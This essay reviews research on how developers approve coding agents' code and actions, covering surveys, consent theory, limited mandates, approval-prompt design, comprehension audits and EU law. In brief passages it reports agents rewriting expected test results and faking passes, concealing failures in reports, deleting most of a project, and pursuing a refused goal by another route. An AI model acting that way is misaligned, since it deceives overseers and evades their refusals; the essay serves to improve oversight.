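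The error can be large. Older adults in the NameDrop experiment told Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch that they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. The comparison isn't exact, since people were recalling sign-ups from years before and may have cared more about a real account. Still, for their reports to be accurate, they would have had to spend about 14 times as long on the real policies. Some participants wrote that they "should" read such texts, which suggests that part of the gap comes from people reporting what they think is right rather than what they did.

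Developers' accounts of how they review code can be more accurate. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled certain passages as AI-written for some participants but not others, although people had written all of the code. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Participants did look at it for longer, by up to 15 seconds (about 60%) on a 25-line passage. But their eyes made jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code, whereas closer reading usually shortens the jumps.

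Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time did not lead developers to read in more detail. That may be a little harsh, because spending longer on a passage is part of what people mean by thoroughness. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure how many of the faults participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Developers may be better at identifying which code they read more carefully than at judging how carefully they read it.

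### Careful with code, less careful with actions

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents about both kinds of approval. They recruited people through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions. Basic checks removed 122, including duplicates and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. The researchers then dropped 251 submissions from the social media group that were completed in under 13 minutes, and another seven after inspecting them by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

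Such heavy screening was probably necessary, but it may have removed real developers who rush through surveys and may also rush through approval prompts. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, although neither group is a random sample of developers.

About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 67% among the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether someone reviews code carefully is therefore a poor guide to how they answer approval prompts.

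The 61% sounds worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and a respondent needed only one to be counted. For single types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible. Doing so is harder to defend for sensitive files, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone.

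Wu and colleagues suggest that code gets more care because a diff stays on the screen and people can return to it. To answer a prompt, they have to interrupt other work and predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet. In line with this, respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. But this was one of many comparisons, and another pointed in the opposite direction: people who consulted documentation were more likely to let agents read sensitive files without close review.

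Accountability may also matter, since colleagues can see who merged a bad change but often nobody else knows who approved a command. Of the respondents, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs, while only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about such problems is unlikely to make people careless. People who do riskier work may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, and some respondents may simply have ticked more boxes in the survey.

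In the whole sample, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some of those approvals may still have been informed, since informed consent doesn't require complete understanding. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of online comments, called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-written code after the fact "miserable".

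Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| What respondents wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% |
| A view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what the agent can access or do | 34% |
| A way to contain or undo mistakes | 19% |

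In 59% of the answers, people asked for at least one of the last three. Making the model more accurate would not by itself provide any of them.

### Reading according to risk

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at prompts, interviewing 18 practitioners and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

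Most respondents paid more attention to requests that looked riskier. For example, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a good use of limited time when a request's wording reveals its risk, but the wording of `npm test` does not.

Refusing can also be less effective than it looks. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee had meant to reject the whole approach but had refused only certain commands, and couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the intended limits.

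### Four kinds of oversight

Prompts are only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers with experience of agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They describe four kinds of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
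- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

The developers rarely watched their agents work, possibly because the tasks were small and quick. These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and habits may have changed since. In the survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

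People discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight. Several found it hard because they had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out where and how to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reviewing the code to reading someone else's handwriting.

When a developer asks the agent to fix one problem, it may also change other parts of the code, so some interviewees felt they had to review everything again. If the 1,500-line payment change needed three rounds of corrections, the programmer would read 6,000 lines in all, which takes at least 15 hours at the recommended rates. Comparing each version with the last takes much less time, but an unchanged line can still behave differently when the code around it changes.

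How much people checked also depended on what the code was for. One interviewee read and approved every line in serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) were stricter with code that customers would use. Lighter review makes sense for prototype code, where a fault does little harm, but less so for the commands an agent runs, because an agent building a throwaway demo may have access to the same files and passwords as one building a bank's website.

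### When passing tests are good evidence

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. Some checked its plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent where they knew too little to judge. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". This suggests that developers can read a whole change without understanding it.

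The most useful shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. How much a pass proves depends on which faults the tests can catch. Suppose that ten changes in 100 have a serious fault, and that the tests catch eight of those and never fail a correct change. Then 92 changes pass, two of them faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the tests catch only two of the ten, 98 changes pass, eight of them faulty, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

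One interviewee argued that developers could treat the code as a black box if people reviewed the tests, took full responsibility for them and made sure they covered everything the product was meant to do. That would be sound, but people would still have to read the tests carefully. Experiments and review records suggest that reviewers currently give tests less attention than other code.

The agent must also not be able to weaken the tests. Zhong and colleagues found three reports of agents that changed the expected results in tests instead of fixing the code, and in one of them the agent also faked test results. The programmer should therefore independently run a version of the tests that the agent hasn't edited.

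For the payment library, tests that people wrote before the change would be good evidence that ordinary refunds still work, but they would probably miss the double refund. Tests also tend to miss unwanted extras, such as a password in a log file, because people can only test for problems they have thought of.

### What people report after an accident

Other accounts come from people whose agents damaged, deleted or leaked files. Of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the action would do, so six involved both.

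Users who turned approvals off authorised a broad range of actions in advance, so they had no prompts to read and couldn't check each action before it ran. One person using the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A clearer prompt would have helped only if this person had kept prompts on.

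When an approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do, the remedy is better information, such as a list of the files the command will change. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts also drive people to switch approvals off.

Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for people who saw a clearly dangerous command and approved it anyway, although most testers in Anthropic's trial with planted commands did this. Such cases may be underreported, because someone who complains in public that an agent deleted their files has little reason to add that they approved the command.

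### Where the accounts are kinder to reviewers

Developers' accounts of what makes review difficult fit the other evidence well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and in experiments with planted faults, reviewers found a smaller share of the faults in longer changes. The interviewees who put so much effort into planning also resemble the Claude Code users in Anthropic's logs, who reject plans far more often than prompts.

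In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Part of this difference in attention may be real, since people have more to lose on their own computers. But the survey relied on volunteers, and developers who care about permissions are probably more willing to answer questions about them.

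People also can't report mistakes they never discovered. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about software development with AI, and 99% said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. That answer can't reflect bugs that nobody has found, or that nobody has traced to the AI's code. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, about half the share who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. The stricter wording, "every line", probably explains some of that difference.

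Developers' claims to understand their agents need the most caution. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which make a vague sense of understanding harder to maintain. A survey could also test understanding by showing respondents a few commands and asking which files each one would change.

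## What informed approval of an agent's output requires

Hardly anyone in these experiments and surveys understood everything they approved. Whether their approvals were informed depends on how much understanding consent requires, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that.

### Whether people must understand what they consent to

Faden and Beauchamp require a substantial understanding of the material facts. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI work without comprehension "meaningless". That is a fair description of such approval as a check, but it still authorises the work. The owner who merged the payment change unread still let the code into the shop and became responsible for the double refunds.

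Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), give a narrower account of consent as a waiver. People ordinarily have a claim not to be cut open, and a patient who consents to an operation sets that claim aside for a particular purpose. The patient has to understand which claim they are waiving, but needn't know everything the surgeon knows. The surgeon's explanation must be intelligible, relevant and accurate enough, and the patient must be able to assess it.

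Manson and O'Neill point out that people consent to an action under a description, and don't thereby consent to everything the action turns out to involve. Approving a prompt therefore permits only what the prompt describes. If a programmer agrees to "run the test suite" and the script also uploads the customer list, the programmer hasn't consented to the upload, because the description didn't cover it.

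The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn addressed a similar problem with printed contracts in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that buyers specifically agree to the few terms they bargained over and to the general type of deal. They also give blanket assent to whatever else is on the seller's form, provided it isn't unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undermine the terms they bargained over. On this view, the students who joined NameDrop accepted its ordinary terms without reading them, but were not bound by the clause requiring them to give up their first-born child.

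Blanket assent describes well what a programmer gives when approving a long diff. They accept ordinary code that does the job, but not a fault that affects refunds. But the idea works for contracts largely because a court can strike out an outrageous clause before anyone has to comply with it. A shell command takes effect at once, and a court can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. Llewellyn's solution therefore suits the parts of an agent's output that someone can still undo.

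Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue that lawmakers should largely abandon mandatory disclosures. The texts are too long and too numerous, and people don't want to make most of the decisions they are meant to inform. Clearer wording doesn't help much, because even a clear notice competes with all the others for attention. Their argument is strong for 8,000-word policies and 1,500-line diffs but weaker for short prompts, because in the study by Hossain and colleagues, adding the right facts to a prompt more than halved the share of forbidden actions that volunteers approved. A log can also be useful even if no approver reads it, because it can help someone investigate an accident later.

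Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), accepts that most consent to data collection is a fiction but doesn't want the law to abandon it. He would treat such consent as a weak permission that obliges the company to ask properly, respect what people reasonably expect, act loyally towards them and not expose them to unreasonable risk. Under the same approach, a click approving an unread diff would let an agent's work go ahead, but it wouldn't excuse the agent's maker if the work did something no user would expect. These duties would be harder to enforce for agents, because privacy law has regulators, while a programmer whose agent leaks a password may have only the maker's terms of service to rely on.

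Manson and O'Neill, Llewellyn, and Solove disagree about a lot, but none of them expects people to understand everything they agree to, and all of them limit what an uninformed "yes" can permit.

### Consent to a limited mandate

A promising compromise is to have people consent to the limits themselves. The person approves a mandate, which states what the work is for, what the agent may touch and the worst outcome it may cause. For the payment library, the mandate could be:

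- *Purpose:* move the shop to the new library without changing what customers pay or get back.
- *Boundaries:* edit only a copy of the shop's code, use only the payment company's test system, and send nothing to anyone else.
- *Worst permitted outcome:* the copy is ruined and a day's work is lost.

Even the shopkeeper who can't read code can understand this in under a minute. It comes much closer to giving them the material facts than the diff does. Faden and Beauchamp already allow people to authorise whatever falls within general guidelines.

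To be worth consenting to, a mandate has to be testable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* defines an agent's scope as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how much the agent does by itself, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the types of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain it. Each part can turn out to be false. The claim about actions fails if the agent's access rights allow something outside A⁺, and the claim about controls fails if a control appears in the documents but isn't running. The claim also expires after a set time, or sooner if the model, the tools or the access rights change in an important way. The shop's mandate should expire for the same reasons, because the programmer agreed to what one particular agent could do with certain tools. The formula has no term for the worst permitted outcome, though, which is probably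 what an approver most needs to know.

A mandate can fail even when the agent obeys every part of it, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a broader mandate lets the agent read customer records, write help pages and publish them. If the agent copies a few real records into a help page and publishes it, it has leaked customers' data through three permitted steps. Nobody can check all the combinations in advance, since 40 actions make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles* requires a separate profile for each deployed combination of capabilities. A limit on results is more useful than a longer list of actions. The rule "nothing from a customer record may leave the copy" covers all of these combinations, provided the software can trace where data came from.

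Boundaries also depend on the software that enforces them. Someone who allows all `python` commands, believing that the worst outcome is a failed test, has misunderstood the limits that a mandate should make clear. The mandate's purpose also needs interpretation, and Anthropic's automated check sometimes treated an instruction as permission for more than the user meant.

Finally, an agent can stay within its boundaries and still produce a fault. The double refund defeats the purpose of the work, but the agent edited only files it was allowed to edit, and the harm begins after the programmer releases the code. A mandate can therefore replace many prompts to approve commands, but code that will run by itself for years still needs review.

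### Seven requirements for an approval prompt

Some actions will still need a person's decision. The evidence suggests seven requirements for the way an agent asks.

| Requirement | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Few requests | Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more other prompts |
| Effects in plain words | In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of forbidden requests with a short prompt and 24% when the prompt showed the consequence |
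| The user's own limits restated | In Yan's experiment, people approved 24 of 56 actions that matched examples they had earlier wanted to forbid |
| Approval bound to the exact action | Anthropic found that 43% of Claude Code users had rules that in practice allowed almost any command |
| Claims that someone can check | When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put ticks beside an agent's claims, people were as confident in wrong answers as in right ones |
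| Time to read | Reviewers in the study by Baum and colleagues found 59% of the faults in a short change and 35% in longer ones, which they read faster |
| A workable refusal | Lin found that hiding the other options behind extra clicks strongly affected people's choices about cookies |

Software can bind an approval to the exact action by using a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. When the programmer approves `npm test`, the software records the hashes of the script and of the files it runs. If any hash differs when the command starts, the approval no longer applies. This conflicts with the aim of asking rarely, because an agent that keeps editing its tests would need a new approval after each edit. It makes more sense to require exact approvals only for actions that reach outside the agent's copy of the project, and to let a rule decide the rest.

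Restating the user's limits is easy when the user has written them down. An approval prompt could put "You asked to send only the totals" directly above "This file contains 1,204 invoice rows". The user can then decide without having to remember what they asked for an hour ago.

A short delay can give people time to read a prompt, but reviewing a diff can take two hours, and only an employer can give them that time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as targets for the volume of output. Refusing an action should also stop the agent from pursuing the same result another way, which Codex did after one interviewee refused.

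These findings come from separate experiments, several of them small, and none tested a prompt that meets all seven requirements. The requirements might work less well together than the individual results suggest, if only because meeting them all makes the prompt longer.

### Who writes the summary

Summarising can keep a prompt short. A person reading at average speed can finish a 200-word summary of the payment change in 50 seconds, whereas the diff takes hours. But the person then approves a description of the change, and has to trust whoever wrote it.

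Suppose a summary mentions a serious fault with probability s. The reader notices a fault with probability a if the summary mentions it, and with probability b if it doesn't. The detection rate is then

d = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If s is 90%, a is 80%, and b is zero because nobody opens the diff any more, people catch 72% of the faults, which would be higher than most of the detection rates in the experiments. But s varies between faults. If the agent has no information about how the new library handles repeated refunds, its summary can't include the problem, so both s and the detection rate are zero for that fault. An agent's summary of its own work is therefore least useful for the mistakes the agent failed to detect, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to find.

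An agent may also describe its work wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of actions. Software can do part of this by listing the files an agent changed, the addresses it contacted and the records it deleted, without relying on the agent's account. But checking a claim such as "refunds work as before" requires a test. An approval prompt should therefore separate what the software recorded from what the agent claims. A second model could write the summary instead, which helps if the two models make different mistakes, but models that learned from the same documentation may miss the same problems.

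Mitchell and colleagues also describe how summaries could get worse over time. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training rewards that kind of text.

Trusting a summary can still be sensible. Patients rely on a surgeon's explanation without reading the textbook, partly because surgeons are trained and can lose their licence. An agent has no licence, so a team would need another reason to trust it, such as a record of how well its summaries matched the full changes when someone checked a random sample.

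### A change, a deletion and 40 commands

Suppose the shop's agent proposes the 1,500-line change, asks to delete the old library's database, and needs to run 40 routine commands. In the simplest arrangement, the programmer answers 41 prompts and reviews the whole diff. That takes four to eight hours at 30 seconds a prompt and 200 to 400 lines an hour.

The programmer doesn't need to approve most of the commands individually if they can't do damage. The agent works on a copy of the code in an isolated environment, which holds no customer data or live passwords and can reach only a few approved addresses. Of the 40 commands, 36 read, edit or test files in the copy, and one standing rule allows them all. Another three download packages from a list the team has checked. The last would install a package that isn't on the list, so the programmer sees a prompt with the package's name, its publisher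 and the reason for installing it. A malicious package couldn't steal customer data or live passwords from the isolated environment, but it could do harm if it went live with the rest of the change, so this prompt is worth a minute of the programmer's time.

The deletion is the only request that could be irreversible, so the software first makes it reversible. It offers to disconnect the database and keep it for 30 days, and it restores a backup to confirm that the backup works. The programmer then sees this:

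> Disconnect the database `oldpay`, which holds 214,000 payments. The refund program last read it yesterday. You asked to keep everything customers need for refunds.

The second sentence comes from the database's own access log, not from the agent. It gives the programmer a good reason to refuse, which the command `DROP DATABASE oldpay` alone would not have done. The programmer checks the log for three minutes and answers "no", and the agent continues with the rest of the work.

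A program can repeat the mechanical edits in the diff and confirm that it gets the same result. If this verifies 1,000 lines, a person reads the other 500, which include the tests and everything that handles money. A person needs to read the edits that handle money even if they look mechanical, because the line that causes the double refund only replaces one name with another.

The reviewer may still miss the fault, since the file that repeats refund requests isn't in the diff. The mandate offers some protection because its purpose includes not changing what customers get back. The team can therefore cap total refunds on an order at what the customer paid, using a limit the agent can't edit. That would stop a second full refund, but not a second refund of half the price. Releasing the change to 1% of customers first would reduce the losses from any fault that these checks miss.

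| | Contained or made reversible | Settled by a rule or program | What a person sees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 commands | Isolated copy without live data | 39 commands | One prompt about a new package | 1 minute |
| Database deletion | Disconnection for 30 days, tested backup | No permanent deletion by the agent | The effect, the last use and the user's own limit | 3 minutes |
| 1,500-line change | Release to 1% of customers, cap on refunds | 1,000 mechanical lines | 500 lines | 75 to 150 minutes |

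The total is between one and a half and two and three-quarter hours, including ten minutes to write the mandate. All the numbers except the reviewing rates are illustrative. Setting up the isolated environment and the backups also takes work, but a team can reuse them. Reviewing the 500 lines takes nearly all of the remaining time, so asking the agent for a smaller change would save more time than improving the prompts further.

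### What is left for people to do

In Anthropic's trial, adding the testers' refusals to the automated check's would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. If that holds in ordinary use, looking for dangerous commands one by one is a poor use of a programmer's time.

An automated check can only compare an action with what a person wants, and that person has to decide what they want. They can also change their mind, and a log of their earlier instructions would not show the change.

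Someone also has to review any automated checks. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. People would probably learn more about the oversight's weaknesses by examining a sample of its decisions than by approving each action a second time.

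Somebody must answer for the result as well, but it is fair to blame people only for what they could have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Approval prompts could easily have the same effect, because the log records a programmer's name beside a command that runs a script they never saw.

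It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party controlled. The approver would answer for effects that the prompt made clear and that they had time to consider. The company that built the agent would answer for effects that its prompt hid, and an employer for a workload that left no time to read. This fits Faden and Beauchamp's condition that an authoriser bears full responsibility only if the other party wasn't negligent.

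Ben Green makes a related criticism of lawmakers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. The policies can also do harm, because the presence of a person makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that the planned oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

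Mitchell and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but focus more on helping the overseer. They worry that working with agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial automation in 1983. Their proposals include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, and take turns on long or risky jobs. They also propose that someone other than the person who benefits from an agent's output approve it.

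Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better tools will be enough by arguing that explanations can themselves be wrong and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. This is a convincing reason to change working conditions as well as software, but it doesn't show that the remedies work. Their inventory is based largely on research into other kinds of automation, and they ask others to evaluate it with agents. They also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Green's demand for evidence should therefore come first, because support that doesn't raise the detection rate leaves the overseer just as exposed to blame.

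### How to test whether approval is informed

Planted requests provide this evidence most directly. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The test should also include requests that look odd but are harmless, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

Results from planted requests are too imprecise to judge individuals quickly. A programmer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate of about 30% to 70%, and planting 20 requests at one a week takes about five months. A company can learn more by pooling results across a team or by comparing two designs of the prompt.

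Planted requests have other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews. Any such measure can also stop working once people aim for a good score. For example, reviewers might learn to recognise the planted requests and catch all of them while missing real ones.

Decision times are easy to collect, but they can prove only that someone didn't read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complicated. In *Agent Reliability Profiles*, a claim about an agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". These are useful warning signs, but a programmer who correctly recognises a safe command for the hundredth time produces the same pattern.

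Someone may catch a planted deletion and still not know what the payment change does. To test understanding directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble a thesis defence and are designed for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research or engineering, studies it and calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

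At least one person has to be able to answer for each important aspect. The auditor tries to establish what the team understood when it made the contribution, not what it has learned since. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has remedied the gap in its understanding.

The auditors don't need to examine everything. If a share f of all contributions would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

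1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every lack of understanding. If they recognised only 80%, the 17 audits would rise to 21. The same formula applies to an agent's summaries. If 5% of them leave out something important, comparing 45 random summaries with the full changes gives a 90% chance of finding at least one omission.

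The audits would take a lot of time. If two auditors met three team members for 90 minutes per audit, seventeen audits would take about 128 person-hours in meetings alone. Preparation could easily take longer, because auditors need a specialist's expertise and detailed knowledge of the company's code. Bodkin and colleagues expect outside auditors to work with a company over an extended period. They acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with the method, and they propose a pilot in which the results wouldn't yet restrict development.

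A pass wouldn't show that every approval was informed, though it may be enough to keep a large project safe. The team answers collectively, so it can pass even if the person who pressed "approve" understood nothing, as long as a colleague understood the output.

Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid a moral crumple zone by ruling out disciplinary action and poor performance reviews for people who fail. This is sensible, but a team that has just delayed a major release may not feel free of blame. The online shop could use a much quicker version, in which a colleague picks a merged change at random once a week and spends ten minutes asking the approver what happens when something goes wrong.

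### What European law requires

The two European laws closest to this subject don't require proof that a person understood a particular output before approving it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers the use of personal data. Under Article 7, a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person consented. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and refusing must not put people at a disadvantage. The company must explain, in language an average person can follow, who it is, what data it wants and why, and that people can withdraw their consent. If it wants to send marketing emails and also pass customers' details to other companies, it must ask about each separately.

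The law is stricter than most approval prompts in one respect, because it requires consent to be specific, and a permission as broad as "anything Python can do" would hardly count. But it mainly regulates how companies ask. A company can comply by giving a clear notice, offering a real choice and recording the answer, without finding out whether the person read the notice. The law is therefore closer to the view that people need a fair chance to understand than to Faden and Beauchamp's view that they must actually understand.

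A programmer's approval also can't replace other people's consent. The payments in the old database belong to the shop's customers, who never saw the prompt.

These consent rules are in force, but they may matter less for AI in future. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would let companies cite a "legitimate interest" to process personal data for developing and operating AI, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, although its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the law will not change until the institutions agree.

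The EU's AI Act deals with oversight rather than consent. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't normally apply to a shop's coding agent. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

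Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act after delays in preparing technical standards. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

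The article's list of abilities overlaps with the seven requirements, especially on refusal. But it sets no detection rate, and making people aware of automation bias may not change what they do. After three weeks of reviewing phone apps, the students were still very concerned about risky permissions but refused fewer of them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and context that cause the bias, and that the duty to raise awareness of it will be hard to enforce.

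Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. If each catches half the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three quarters. They will catch fewer if the second person looks less closely because a colleague has already confirmed the match.
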